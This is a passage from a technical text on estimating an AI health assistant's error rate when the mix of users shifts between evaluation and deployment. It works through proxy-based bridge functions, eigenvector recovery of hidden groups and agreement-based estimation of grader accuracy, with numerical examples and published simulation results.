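The argument fails if X directly affects Y, because the gap might then arise from personal details causing errors even among people with the same intent and the same kind of request. The developer can see this effect by running steps 1 and 2 on all the messages together, which ignores the concept and leaves a link between details and errors within each group. The eigenvalues are then 0.047 and 0.309 instead of the groups' overall error rates of 0.06 and 0.27, and the recovered shares who answer yes are 13% and 66% instead of 10% and 80%.

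Removing W is just as damaging. Without it, only the message and the error would carry information about the group for a given value of C, and many different groupings could produce the same relationship between them. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that even simpler causal quantities can't be determined in general from such data. They show that their proof fails without their conditions, but not that the conditions are necessary.

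They also list earlier methods that don't need a concept. These require knowing P(W | U), having a prior distribution for it, or observing U without error in part of the population. A developer could do the last of these by interviewing a random sample of testers about why they were asking. The interviews would directly measure how often people with each intent answer yes, replacing steps 1 and 2.

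### Error on each kind of message without a concept

The groups' own error rates depend on getting P(W | U) right, but the chance of error on each kind of message doesn't. If W has as many values as there are groups, P(W | U) cancels out of the final result. Steps 3 and 5 multiply by its inverse, and the ratios from step 4 contain the table itself. What remains is

Q(L = 1 | x) = Σ P(L = 1, w | x) × r(w) / Σ P(w | x) × r(w)

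Both sums run over the values of W, and r(w) are the proxy weights from the one-proxy estimate, 0.143 for people who answered no and 3.71 for people who answered yes. For messages with personal details,

(0.076 × 0.143 + 0.117 × 3.71) / (0.573 × 0.143 + 0.427 × 3.71) = 0.268

The concept is therefore needed to prove that the groups can be recovered, but not to estimate the error on each kind of message. With real text, the developer could train a classifier on the evaluation records to predict errors from messages, weighting each record by r(W). Negative weights could make training unstable.

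Recovering the groups is still useful because the developer can then work out the highest average error that any future mix of them could have. If the error rate is 0.06 in one group and 0.27 in the other, the average cannot exceed 0.27. The proxy weights give the average error only for mixes whose messages the developer has already seen.

### Simulations

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data with two hidden groups. One group made up 10% of the evaluation population and up to 90% of the deployment population. The input was a pair of numbers that tended to differ between the groups, the concept was three yes-or-no properties, and the label could take two values. Each dataset had 10,000 samples. They chose settings in which the relationship between input and label differed greatly between the groups.

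To test the six-step algorithm, they sorted the inputs into two clusters and treated the cluster as X. At the largest shift, the probabilities from the evaluation data had a root-mean-square error of 0.194 against the true Q(Y | X). The algorithm reduced this error by about 71%, to 0.056. Probabilities estimated from labelled deployment data had an error of 0.004.

Clustering discards information, and counting every combination of values becomes impractical when there are many variables. For continuous inputs, they also trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The encoder assigned each evaluation record to a hidden group based on X, C, Y and W. Separate decoders reconstructed X and W from the group alone, C from the group and X, and Y from the group and C. This structure matches the assumed independences. Once every record has a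 group, ordinary classifiers can estimate P(U | X) and P(Y | X, U) for use in the adjustment formula.

The table gives results in deployment at the largest shift, averaged over ten training runs. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random case with Y = 1 than to one with Y = 0, so random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Log loss measures how good the predicted probabilities are, and lower is better.

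| Method | AUROC | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.686 | 0.797 | 0.398 |
| Covariate-shift weighting | 0.327 | 0.920 | 0.421 |
| Label-shift correction | 0.679 | 0.588 | 0.846 |
| Autoencoder without the structure | 0.673 | 0.794 | 0.393 |
| Structured autoencoder | 0.813 | 0.892 | 0.253 |
| Hidden group known in evaluation | 0.917 | 0.932 | 0.164 |
| Trained on deployment labels | 0.919 | 0.934 | 0.166 |

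In the evaluation, the adjustment formula did about as well as training on deployment labels when the hidden group was known, so almost all the remaining loss came from having to recover the groups. The structured autoencoder closed a little over half of the AUROC gap between no adaptation and the known-group result, while an autoencoder without that structure did no better than no adaptation.

Which method does best depends on the measure. Covariate-shift weighting ranked cases worse than guessing but had higher accuracy than the structured autoencoder, which can happen when one label is much more common than the other. Of the three measures, log loss is the most relevant to estimating a model's error, because that estimate is an average of predicted probabilities. The structured autoencoder clearly had the best log loss among methods that didn't know the hidden group. But the experiments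 scored predictions for individual cases and didn't test how closely the methods estimate the average error of a fixed model.

### Noisy proxies and complicated inputs

The eigenvector method also has a version for continuous data, which replaces the tables of shares with estimated probability densities. It improved on the unadapted model when the proxy indicated the right group about 98% of the time or more, but did worse than the unadapted model when the proxy was right about 84% of the time. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had even centred its density estimates on the simulation's true averages, which a developer wouldn't know. The structured autoencoder was less sensitive to noise and still helped at 84%.

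The question in the health assistant's evaluation is about as noisy as that weakest proxy, since 10% of one group and 20% of the other answer it wrongly. The eigenvector approach can still work with this much noise, because the 71% improvement with clustered inputs came from the same weak proxy. Problems arise when the developer also has to estimate densities and then invert them.

Tsai and colleagues later reran both methods on this task and found that both performed worse as the shift grew. Adding the proxy from deployment didn't improve the eigenvector version. Tsai and colleagues' own method, which doesn't recover the groups, scored almost the same at every size of shift, but it used both the proxy and the concept from deployment.

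Tsai and colleagues also warn that a model of the whole dataset may use much of its capacity on variation unrelated to the shift. Walker, Gretton and Sahani (2023), in *Prediction under Latent Subgroup Shifts with High-Dimensional Observations*, tested this by adding random numbers to the input. As they added more, the structured autoencoder's accuracy fell to that of an unadapted model. The autoencoder has to reconstruct the entire input, so the noise takes up space in the compressed version and leaves less for the hidden group.

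Their alternative, a recognition-parametrised model, trains one network to infer the group from X and another to infer it from W, using only the information that each shares with the other variables. It doesn't reconstruct the input or the proxy. Its accuracy stayed high as the noise increased. The comparison somewhat favoured it, because it used the true number of groups, two, while the autoencoders used five. But Walker and colleagues report that the autoencoders did worse with two.

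They also tested the model with photographs as both input and proxy. It adapted to the shift when it had enough training data, while an unadapted network did poorly however much data it had. The data still came from a simulation with three hidden groups and a concept with only three values.

Prompts resemble the noisy inputs in these tests. Health questions vary mostly in ways that reveal little about why the person is asking, such as the condition mentioned or the length of the sentences. An autoencoder that reconstructs prompts would probably group them by topic or style before it grouped them by intent.

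### Concept variables for free-text prompts

A concept is in one way easier to obtain than a proxy. Unlike a proxy, it is supposed to be related to the prompt, so the developer can compute it from the prompt. But it must capture everything in the prompt that affects the label within each group, which is difficult.

This is most plausible when the label has a definite meaning and a known set of facts determines it. Suppose a model reads a patient's message and chooses between self-care, an appointment and an ambulance. If a written protocol determines the right choice from a symptom checklist and the patient's circumstances, the completed checklist could serve as C, with the circumstances as part of U. Given C and U, the right choice would not depend on the wording of the message.

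Even so, the checklist might not work as a concept for the model's error. The model's input is the whole message, and an odd phrase could lead to the wrong choice without changing which choice is right. The developer can avoid this by applying the method to the right choice and then comparing the result with the model's output. Another option is to make the output part of C, which is easy with three possible outputs but harder with open-ended answers, because they can take countless forms.

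For open-ended advice, the label is itself a judgement of the model's answer, so C would have to summarise everything about a prompt that affects how likely the model is to go wrong. That might include ambiguity, spelling, language, length and any false assumption in the question, and a list of ten properties would almost certainly leave something out.

The concept also can't be too detailed, because Steps 1 and 2 compare people with the same value of C, and the prompts of those people still have to differ between the hidden groups. If C were the full prompt, X would not vary among them and F would have no inverse. The concept therefore has to include everything relevant to the error but leave out enough of what reveals the intent.

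The concept also can't be too close to the label. In a test on chest X-rays, Tsai and colleagues used a numerical summary of the radiologist's report as the concept, and the label was whether that report mentioned an abnormality. Such a concept largely satisfies the requirement that X be unrelated to Y given U and C, and their method recovered much of the performance lost to the shift. But if the report fully determined the label, the label would be equally common in every hidden group once C was known. The eigenvalues would then be equal, and the eigenvectors couldn't separate the groups. Using a grader's notes on an assistant's answers as the concept would cause the same problem.

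Although nobody observes U, a developer with a candidate concept can partly check the assumptions by running steps 1 and 2 separately for each value of C. If the assumptions hold, requests for facts and requests for recommendations should both give shares of 10% and 80% answering yes, apart from sampling error. If the shares clearly differ between the two kinds of request, an assumption has failed.

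## Using several evaluation populations or proxies recorded in deployment

The estimators so far used one evaluation and only the inputs from deployment. Some developers have more data, for example because they ask users about the purpose of a task in the live product as well as in testing, or because they have evaluated the same model on several groups of people. The extra data can replace some of the earlier assumptions, though each method that uses it adds its own requirements.

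### The proxy and a concept in deployment

Tsai and colleagues first consider a case in which the deployment logs contain the proxy W and the concept C as well as the input, so that only the label is missing. With the error L in place of the label, the developer looks for a bridge h that satisfies

E_P[L | c, x] = Σ h(w, c) × P(w | c, x) for every c and x

The sum runs over the values of W. Tsai and colleagues prove that the same h works in deployment:

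E_Q[L | x] = Σ h(w, c) × Q(w, c | x)

Here the sum runs over the values of both W and C. The proof follows the one-proxy argument, except that the mix of groups must vary enough between inputs with the same concept, instead of between values of W. For each concept, h then averages to the right error in every hidden group, in both the evaluation and deployment.

The proof doesn't recover U or require the developer to know how many groups there are, and it also works when U is continuous. Averaging the second equation over all inputs gives the error rate in Q as E_Q[h(W, C)], the average of h over the deployment logs.

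For the health assistant, W is the answer to the question about a personal decision, and C records whether the message asks for a recommendation or for facts. Among requests for recommendations, 21% of people who gave no personal details answered yes, and the error rate was 0.181. Among those who gave details, 43% answered yes, and the error rate was 0.261. The equations are

0.789 × h(no) + 0.211 × h(yes) = 0.181

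0.573 × h(no) + 0.427 × h(yes) = 0.261

The solution is 0.103 and 0.474. The same calculation for requests for facts completes the bridge:

| Request | Answer | h | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | No | 0.024 | 35.0% |
| Facts | Yes | 0.181 | 28.2% |
| Recommendation | No | 0.103 | 13.0% |
| Recommendation | Yes | 0.474 | 23.8% |

The average of h over deployment is 0.186, the true error rate.

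The one-proxy estimator gave the same figure without a concept or deployment values of W, but it relied on the assumption that people with the same intent write the same way in both populations. The average of h doesn't need that assumption. Suppose a redesigned form encourages everyone to say more, so that personal details appear in 40% of messages from people who are studying and 90% of messages from people making a decision. The true error rate and the average of h are then both 0.202. The one-proxy estimate is 0.270, because it is calculated as if all the extra detail came from a change in who is asking.

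The concept is still necessary because a bridge that depended only on W would require assuming that personal details have no effect on the error once intent is fixed. They do have an effect, and with that bridge the estimate for the original deployment would be 0.239.

### Several evaluation populations

A good concept is hard to find for free text. Tsai and colleagues show that several evaluation populations can take its place if they contain different mixes of the hidden groups. The deployment logs must contain X and W. The bridge m now depends on both, and it has to fit every evaluation population r:

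E_r[L | x] = Σ m(w, x) × P_r(w | x)

If U and W take finitely many values, there must be at least as many evaluation populations as hidden groups, and W must have at least as many values as there are groups. The mix of groups must also differ enough between populations that, for each input, no group's shares across the populations are a linear combination of the other groups' shares. Populations with identical mixes therefore count as one towards the required number.

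Suppose the developer repeats the health assistant's evaluation at a weekend, when 50% of testers have a personal decision to make instead of 20%. Among people who gave personal details, the share answering yes rises from 43% to 64%, and the error rate rises from 0.193 to 0.256. This gives two equations for the two values of m on such messages. The table compares the resulting bridge with the error rates in the first evaluation:

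| Message and answer | Bridge m | Error rate in the first evaluation | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details, yes | 0.357 | 0.275 | 34.4% |
| Personal details, no | 0.071 | 0.133 | 15.6% |
| No personal details, yes | 0.243 | 0.114 | 17.6% |
| No personal details, no | 0.029 | 0.053 | 32.4% |
| **Average over deployment** | **0.186** | **0.153** | |

The recorded error rates also satisfy the bridge equation for the first evaluation, so we can't tell from that population alone which solution would still hold if the mix changed. At the weekend, more of the people who gave details and answered no have a decision to make, so their error rate is higher than 0.133 and the recorded rates don't satisfy the second equation.

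This version also allows the proxy W to affect the error directly, although W must still be unrelated to the input within each hidden group. The developer could therefore give the model the answer to the question, as long as the model receives it in every evaluation and in deployment.

### Why a continuous hidden factor needs more than extra populations

When U is continuous, no finite number of populations is enough on its own. Tsai and colleagues show this with an example in which U is an angle between −π and π. Among people who send a given message x, the density of U in population r is

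P_r(u | x) = (1 + cos(ru)) / 2π

Suppose there are k evaluation populations, and a candidate bridge misses the error rate at angle u by cos((k + 1)u). Its average miss in population r is

∫ cos((k + 1)u) × (1 + cos(ru)) / 2π du

A cosine averages to zero over the full circle, and so does the product of two cosines with different whole-number frequencies. The integral is therefore zero for every r from 1 to k, and the candidate fits all the evaluation data perfectly. If the deployment population is number k + 1, the two frequencies match and the average miss is 1/2.

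The example also works for realistic error rates if the waves are smaller. Suppose there are three evaluation populations, and the error rate at angle u is 0.2 + 0.2 × cos(4u), which ranges from 0 to 0.4. The measured error rate is 0.20 in all three, so a constant bridge of 0.20 fits them. In the fourth population the true rate is 0.30. Adding that population to the evaluation would rule out this bridge, but not one that differs from the true error rate by a multiple of cos(5u).

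The example requires an error rate that rises and falls faster as the developer adds populations. For many hidden factors, such as how ill a user is, a smoother relationship with the error rate is more plausible. Tsai and colleagues expect the mistake to shrink with more populations if the miss is smooth enough, but they leave how fast it shrinks to future work.

### The two-stage kernel estimator

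With real text or images, the developer can't solve a separate equation for each input. Tsai and colleagues use kernel regression, which predicts the outcome for one record from the outcomes of similar records. The kernel is the function that measures similarity. For the version with a concept, the procedure is:

1. On one part of the evaluation records, learn to predict the distribution of W from X and C. The prediction takes the form of averages of many functions of W.
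2. On the rest of the evaluation records, find the h that minimises

 (1/2n) × Σ (Lⱼ − predicted average of h(W, cⱼ))² + λ × ‖h‖²

The first stage supplies the predicted averages. The last term penalises complicated functions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The third step averages h over the values of W and C in the deployment logs.

Predicting the error on individual messages requires another regression to estimate the distribution of W and C for each input in deployment. The version with several populations uses the population label in the first stage and replaces C with X in the bridge.

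This is a flexible form of the two-stage least squares described earlier. The first stage matters because regressing L directly on W and C would estimate the error rate for each combination of answer and concept, and those rates change with the mix of groups.

Researchers have since developed related estimators for causal effects. *Density Ratio-based Proxy Causal Learning Without Density Ratios* (2025) uses the weighting form of the bridge, and *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026) uses neural networks.

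### How well the predictors adapted

Tsai and colleagues tested how well their method predicts labels for individual cases, not how closely it estimates a fixed model's average error. The method performed well when W and C were recorded in deployment. In one test, the inputs were pictures of a heart at different angles, and the angle was the hidden factor. The method's prediction error stayed close to that of a model trained on deployment labels, even when few evaluation pictures had angles like those in deployment.

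The simulation for several populations had two hidden groups and three evaluation populations with 3,200 records each. The table shows the share of one hidden group in each population and the AUROC in deployment.

| Share in the evaluations → deployment | Pooled data, no adaptation | Best other method | Several-population bridge | Trained on deployment labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30% → 90% | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.885 | 0.943 |
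| 40%, 50%, 60% → 90% | 0.894 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| 70%, 80%, 90% → 40% | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.857 | 0.888 |

In all three tasks, the bridge was the best method that didn't use deployment labels, but it closed only 22% to 77% of the gap between no adaptation and training on deployment labels. Three populations are more than the theory requires for two groups, so the remaining gap comes from estimating the bridge with limited data.

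In another simulation, the method still adapted with only two evaluation populations, even though U was continuous. But that relationship was very smooth, and the product of the proxy and the input was almost exactly a bridge.

The method failed on real chest X-rays. Tsai and colleagues resampled the images to change the relationship between patients' sex and having a normal scan, and used age as the proxy. The hidden factor occurred in 10% of one evaluation population and 20% of the other. The adapted model barely improved on one trained on the pooled data, and it did no better than kernel models that used only the evaluation data. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the populations may have been too few or too similar given the sampling noise.

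### Deployment logs that contain only the proxy

A developer may be unable to keep users' messages at all, perhaps for privacy reasons, but still be able to ask them a question. The formula of Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues, which the one-proxy estimator adapted, covers this case directly:

error rate in Q = P(L = 1 | E) × P(W | E)† × Q(W)

E is the label of the evaluation population, and † marks a generalised inverse. Compared with the one-proxy version, E replaces W and W replaces X.

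With two populations and a yes-or-no question, the formula is a straight line. In the health assistant's weekday evaluation, 24% of people answered yes and the error rate was 0.102. At the weekend, 45% answered yes and the error rate was 0.165. The slope is 0.063 / 0.21 = 0.30. In deployment, 52% answer yes, so the estimate is

0.102 + 0.30 × (0.52 − 0.24) = 0.186

This calculation compares whole populations, so W can be related to the message or the error in any way. It still works if hurried people both misread the question and write vague prompts. But the populations must differ only in their mix of hidden groups. If weekend testers wrote differently from other testers with the same intent, in a way that affected the error, the slope would be wrong.

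The estimate is also less precise when the evaluation populations are similar. The estimate above equals 1.33 times the weekend error rate minus 0.33 times the weekday rate. If only 25% of weekend testers had a decision to make, it would equal 8 times the weekend rate minus 7 times the weekday rate, and these larger weights would magnify sampling error. With 2,000 records from each evaluation and many deployment answers, the standard error would rise from 0.011 to 0.074.

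Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues propose using the condition number of the table of proxy frequencies as a warning sign for this. It measures how much inverting the table can magnify errors. In their simulations, estimates became less accurate as the condition number rose. The condition number calculated from the sample was close to the true one, so a developer can check it before relying on the estimate.

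They also tested their method on Expedia hotel searches, estimating how much appearing first in the results affects whether users click on a hotel. The site's algorithm may place better hotels higher, so a simple comparison can be misleading. The hidden factor was the hotel's other attractions, such as its distance from the city centre, and the proxy was its price band. They treated each hotel as a population. For some searches, Expedia had ordered the hotels at random, which gave a reliable estimate of the true effect for comparison.

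The method used data from 25 hotels to predict the effect for 18 target hotels, and its predictions differed from the randomised estimate by 0.044 on average. Pooling the 25 hotels without correction gave an average difference of 0.051, and adjusting for price as if it were the hidden factor gave 0.053. The method was the most accurate of the three, but its improvement of 0.007 over pooling is small, and the randomised estimates also have sampling error.

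### Proxies that can't tell some hidden values apart

Several hidden groups may answer yes at the same rate. Suppose that some people making a personal decision have a chronic illness and others don't, but 80% of each group answer yes. The developer can't use the answers to distinguish these two groups, however many people respond. Rahiminasab and colleagues, in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, put two values of U in the same latent equivalence class if they produce the same distribution of W. Here, people who are studying form one class, and people making a decision form the other, whether or not they have a chronic illness.

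Rahiminasab and colleagues' method needs enough evaluation populations to separate the classes rather than the individual values of U. For each input, the shares of the classes must vary across populations in as many independent ways as there are classes. Many functions may then satisfy the bridge equation in every evaluation population, but Rahiminasab and colleagues prove that all of these functions give the same prediction in deployment.

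For that prediction to be right, the error must follow the classes too. Rahiminasab and colleagues call this compatibility. There must be one average error gⱼ(x) for each class j such that, in every evaluation population z,

E[L | x, z] = Σ (share of class j given x and z) × gⱼ(x)

This holds if everyone in a class has the same chance of error on a given input, or if the mix of people within each class never changes. But when there are exactly as many populations as classes, the equation has a solution whatever the errors are, so compatibility in the evaluation gives no assurance about deployment.

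Suppose that, among messages with personal details, the error rate is 0.20 for people who are making a decision and have no chronic illness, and 0.50 for those who have one. In both evaluations, two thirds of the people making a decision have no illness, so their average error rate is 0.30 and the bridge fits perfectly. In deployment, one third have no illness, and the average rises to 0.40. The true error rate on these messages is 0.352, but every bridge that fits the evaluations gives 0.268. A third evaluation with a different share of illness could expose the problem, because no pair of class averages would fit all three.

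Rahiminasab and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the proxy misses differences that matter to the outcome. Their simulations contain such differences. In one, the hidden factor is a number between 0 and 1 and the proxy is a noisy sine function of it, so different hidden values can give the same proxy distribution but different outcomes. The sine function also creates infinitely many classes, which no finite set of populations can separate.

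The method still did well in these tests, but it also used a small number of labels from deployment. It chooses the records for which a proxy would be most informative, then adjusts the bridge to fit the labelled cases. The table gives the mean squared error at the largest shift, where lower is better. The last three datasets combine real or standard images and records with simulated outcomes and proxies.

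| Dataset | A few deployment labels, no proxy | Bridge of Tsai and colleagues | Bridge adjusted with a few labels | All deployment labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated numbers | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
| Rotated images | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| Infant health records | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| US census records | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

The adjusted bridge beat both the labels alone and the unadjusted bridge. These results are good evidence for combining a proxy with a few labels, but they don't show that the method would work without labels when its conditions fail.

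### Recovering the groups with neither a concept nor a deployment proxy

Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, recover the hidden groups from inputs, labels and one proxy in the evaluation. They need only inputs from deployment, and those only after training. Their method has three steps:

1. A neural network learns to predict the proxy from the input. It must do so through a small set of hidden groups, which gives the chance that each input comes from each group.
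2. A mixture-of-experts model learns a separate predictor for each group and weights their outputs by those chances.
3. In deployment, the label-shift correction of Lipton and colleagues estimates how the groups' frequencies have changed, and the model adjusts its weights.

To choose the number of groups, they add one at a time until the proxy predictions stop improving on held-out data.

Instead of a concept, the method needs at least one input for each group whose probability of belonging to that group is at least η, where η is more than 1/2. The error in the recovered probabilities is at most proportional to (1 − η) / (2η − 1), which is zero when each group has an input that is certain to belong to it.

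The health assistant's two kinds of message don't meet this requirement, since only 47% of messages with personal details come from people making a decision. Real text might meet it, because a message like "I was prescribed metformin yesterday and feel dizzy" leaves little doubt that the user is making a decision. Prashant and colleagues prove that η approaches 1 as inputs gain more features, provided that each feature adds enough information about the group beyond the earlier ones. Longer prompts satisfy this condition only if the extra words add enough information about the user's purpose.

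A second version uses several evaluation populations instead of the proxy. Only one of them needs labels, because the others are used just to separate the groups. A developer could grade answers from one population and collect ungraded prompts from the rest.

Prashant and colleagues tested the first version on US census data by raising the frequency of a hidden group from 5% to 95%. In the employment prediction task, the hidden factor was disability, and the proxies were public insurance and independent living. Accuracy rose from 0.670 without adaptation to 0.709, compared with 0.702 for the best other method. In the long-commute prediction task, accuracy rose from 0.552 to 0.658, but the proxy was artificial and matched the hidden group 95% of the time.

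Tsai and colleagues' kernel method scored lower in every comparison where it could run, but the tests put it at a disadvantage. It requires both a proxy and several populations, and Prashant and colleagues substituted random noise for whichever was missing. Memory limits also restricted it to 5,000 training records. The kernel method does scale less well, though, because its running time grew with the cube of the number of records, while the neural method's memory use stayed constant.

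### Matching the method to the data

All the methods in the table require coverage. They also require the chance of error for a given input to stay the same within each hidden group.

| Evaluation data | Deployment data | Method | Main further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, errors, proxy | Inputs | One-proxy bridge | The proxy is unrelated to the input and error within each group; the input and proxy both distinguish the groups; each group writes as before |
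| Inputs, errors, proxy, concept | Inputs | Eigenvectors (Alabdulmohsin and colleagues) | As above, with finitely many groups; the input affects the error only through the concept |
| Inputs, errors, proxy, concept | Proxy and concept | Concept bridge (Tsai and colleagues) | The proxy is unrelated to the input and concept within each group; the input affects the error only through the concept |
| Inputs, errors and proxy from several populations | Inputs and proxy | Several-population bridge (Tsai and colleagues) | At least as many populations and proxy values as groups, with different enough mixes; the proxy is unrelated to the input within each group |
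| Errors and proxy from several populations | Proxy | Population formula (Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues) | At least as many populations and proxy values as groups; the populations differ only in their mix of groups |
| Inputs, errors and an imperfect proxy from several populations | Inputs, proxy and a few graded answers | Equivalence classes (Rahiminasab and colleagues) | At least as many populations as classes; the error follows the classes in deployment too |
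| Inputs, errors and a proxy, or one graded population and several ungraded ones | Inputs | Mixture of experts (Prashant and colleagues) | Some inputs nearly reveal each group; each group writes as before |

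## Estimating error from the agreement of independent signals

All the estimators so far use errors that graders recorded in the evaluation, and they assume that the chance of error within each hidden group hasn't changed since. A developer who doesn't trust the old labels can instead treat the true label as the hidden variable. If several signals, such as the verdicts of several graders, carry information about the label, the developer can use how often they agree to estimate how often each one is wrong. This requires only unlabelled data from deployment, but the signals' errors have to be independent.

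### Observers without an answer key

The idea comes from medicine, where a patient's true state is often unknown. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing that state. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes one of Dawid and Skene's datasets, in which five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that the ratings are independent given the patient's true class. Each anaesthetist has a separate confusion matrix, which here holds the probability of each rating given the true class.

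The EM algorithm estimates these matrices by repetition:

1. Guess each patient's true class, for example from the majority opinion.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate every observer's error rates and the frequency of each class.
3. Use these figures to update the probability of each class for each patient, which gives accurate observers more influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

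Two observers are usually too few to estimate error rates from agreement alone. With yes-or-no ratings, each observer has an unknown false-positive rate and false-negative rate, and the frequency of the condition is also unknown. Two observers therefore leave five unknowns, but their ratings supply only three independent frequencies. Three observers leave seven unknowns and supply seven frequencies. Walter and Irwig describe an exception, in which two observers rate people from two populations and have the same error rates in both. This gives six unknowns and six frequencies, which is enough if the condition is more common in one population than in the other. A developer could use this design by running two graders on both the evaluation answers and the deployment answers.

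Walter and Irwig applied the three-observer model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists looked for thickening of the lung's lining. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. The second radiologist seems the least accurate, but the same data could arise if the first and third tended to make the same mistakes.

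### Three graders of a health assistant

Suppose three graders, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, mark each of the health assistant's deployment answers as wrong or acceptable. The developer doesn't know these accuracies. Each grader is as likely to make a mistake on a wrong answer as on an acceptable one, and their mistakes are independent.

Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, write this as

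agreement of i and j = 1 − eᵢ − eⱼ + 2 × eᵢⱼ

where eᵢ is a grader's error rate and eᵢⱼ is the share of answers on which both graders are wrong. Independence means that eᵢⱼ = eᵢ × eⱼ, so the agreement rates are:

- First and second: 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.74
- First and third: 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.66
- Second and third: 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 2 × 0.06 = 0.62

The developer observes these three rates and has to work backwards. Let sᵢ = 1 − 2eᵢ. Under independence, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals sᵢ × sⱼ, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. For the first grader,

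s₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so s₁ = 0.8 and e₁ = 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.20 and 0.30 for the other two. The equation also allows s₁ = −0.8, because graders who were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree equally often. The developer has to rule this out by assuming that the graders do better than chance.

The assistant's own error rate follows from any grader's verdicts. If the true rate is 0.186, as before, the first grader marks 0.186 × 0.9 + 0.814 × 0.1 = 24.9% of answers as wrong. Correcting for the grader's mistakes gives

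(0.249 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.186

### Three views of the input

Steinhardt and Liang extended this approach from verdicts to numerical losses, with parts of the input as the signals. Their three-view assumption has two conditions. The input must divide into three parts, x₁, x₂ and x₃, that are independent once the true label y is fixed. The loss must also be a sum over the parts:

loss = A(x) − f₁(x₁, y) − f₂(x₂, y) − f₃(x₃, y)

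Here fᵥ measures how strongly part v supports label y. The log loss has this form, for example, when a classifier runs a separate neural network on each part, adds up the three scores for each label and converts the totals into probabilities. The term A doesn't involve the label, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate its average.

Let Mᵥ(i, y) be the average score that part v gives to label i when the true label is y. If each part simply votes for one label, Mᵥ is that part's confusion matrix. Let π(y) be the frequency of each label in deployment. The independence of the parts gives the moment equations:

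E[f₁(i)] = Σ π(y) × M₁(i, y)

E[f₁(i) × f₂(j)] = Σ π(y) × M₁(i, y) × M₂(j, y)

E[f₁(i) × f₂(j) × f₃(k)] = Σ π(y) × M₁(i, y) × M₂(j, y) × M₃(k, y)

The sums run over the labels, and the first two equations also hold for the other parts and pairs. Unlabelled data supply the averages on the left. Tensor decomposition, which breaks a three-way table into a sum of simple products, then finds the matrices and the label frequencies. The eigenvector method for hidden user groups exploits the same structure. The estimated loss is

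E[A(x)] − Σ π(y) × [M₁(y, y) + M₂(y, y) + M₃(y, y)]

The method doesn't require the deployment data to resemble the evaluation data. The amount of data needed grows with roughly the cube of the number of labels, but doesn't depend on the size of the input. It also increases if one label is rare or two labels produce similar scores. If the parts carry no information about the label, the error can't be estimated with any amount of data.

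The equations don't determine which column of each matrix belongs to which label. Steinhardt and Liang choose the matching with the lowest loss and call that loss the optimistic risk. It equals the true loss if, among the inputs with any given true label, the model's average loss is lowest when its predictions are scored against that label. In their example of the swapped digits, the optimistic estimate of the error rate would be 0, while the true rate is 1. For panels of language-model judges, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the matching that agrees best with the majority vote, which gives the wrong matching if the majority is usually mistaken.

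Steinhardt and Liang tested their estimator on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They made each test image from three random images of the same digit, taking a third of the pixels from each. To imitate a change between evaluation and deployment, they dimmed the pixels according to their distance from the centre. They had trained the model on 10,000 undimmed images. The method estimated the model's loss accurately from 10,000 unlabelled images at each level of dimming.

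However, the images satisfied the three-view assumption by construction, and dimming each pixel separately preserved it. The experiment is good evidence that the equations can be solved with a realistic amount of data, but it doesn't show that real inputs have three independent parts. In an ordinary picture of a slanted 4, for example, all the pixels reflect the same slant.

The method can handle some of this dependence by using finer classes, such as different ways of writing a 4. The parts then need to be independent only within each finer class, but they have to distinguish all the classes. For the health assistant, the developer might divide wrong answers into obvious and subtle ones, since all graders are more likely to miss the subtle ones. Together with acceptable answers, these make three classes, so each grader would need a scale with at least three points instead of a two-valued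 verdict.

### When two graders share mistakes

Now suppose the first two graders make some of the same mistakes. Their accuracies are still 0.9 and 0.8, but both are wrong on 5% of answers instead of 2%, so they agree 80% of the time. The third grader's mistakes are still independent of theirs, and the other two agreement rates don't change. The calculation for the first grader becomes

s₁² = 0.60 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.80

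which gives an estimated error of 0.053, about half the true figure.

| Grader | True error | Estimate with independent mistakes | Estimate when the first two share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.053 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.165 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.321 |

When two graders share mistakes, the method attributes their extra agreement to accuracy, so it overrates them and underrates the independent grader. Walter and Irwig warn of both effects. They expect shared mistakes to be common, because clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients and because borderline cases are hard for everyone.

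The assistant's estimated error rate is wrong too. It is 0.219 based on the first or second grader's verdicts and 0.149 based on the third's. This discrepancy is a warning sign, but it appears only because the example assumes that each grader's false-positive and false-negative rates are equal. If the two rates can differ, there are seven unknowns for seven frequencies, which leaves no extra data to test the model. Walter and Irwig note that independence can be tested with four observers, though the test may have little power.

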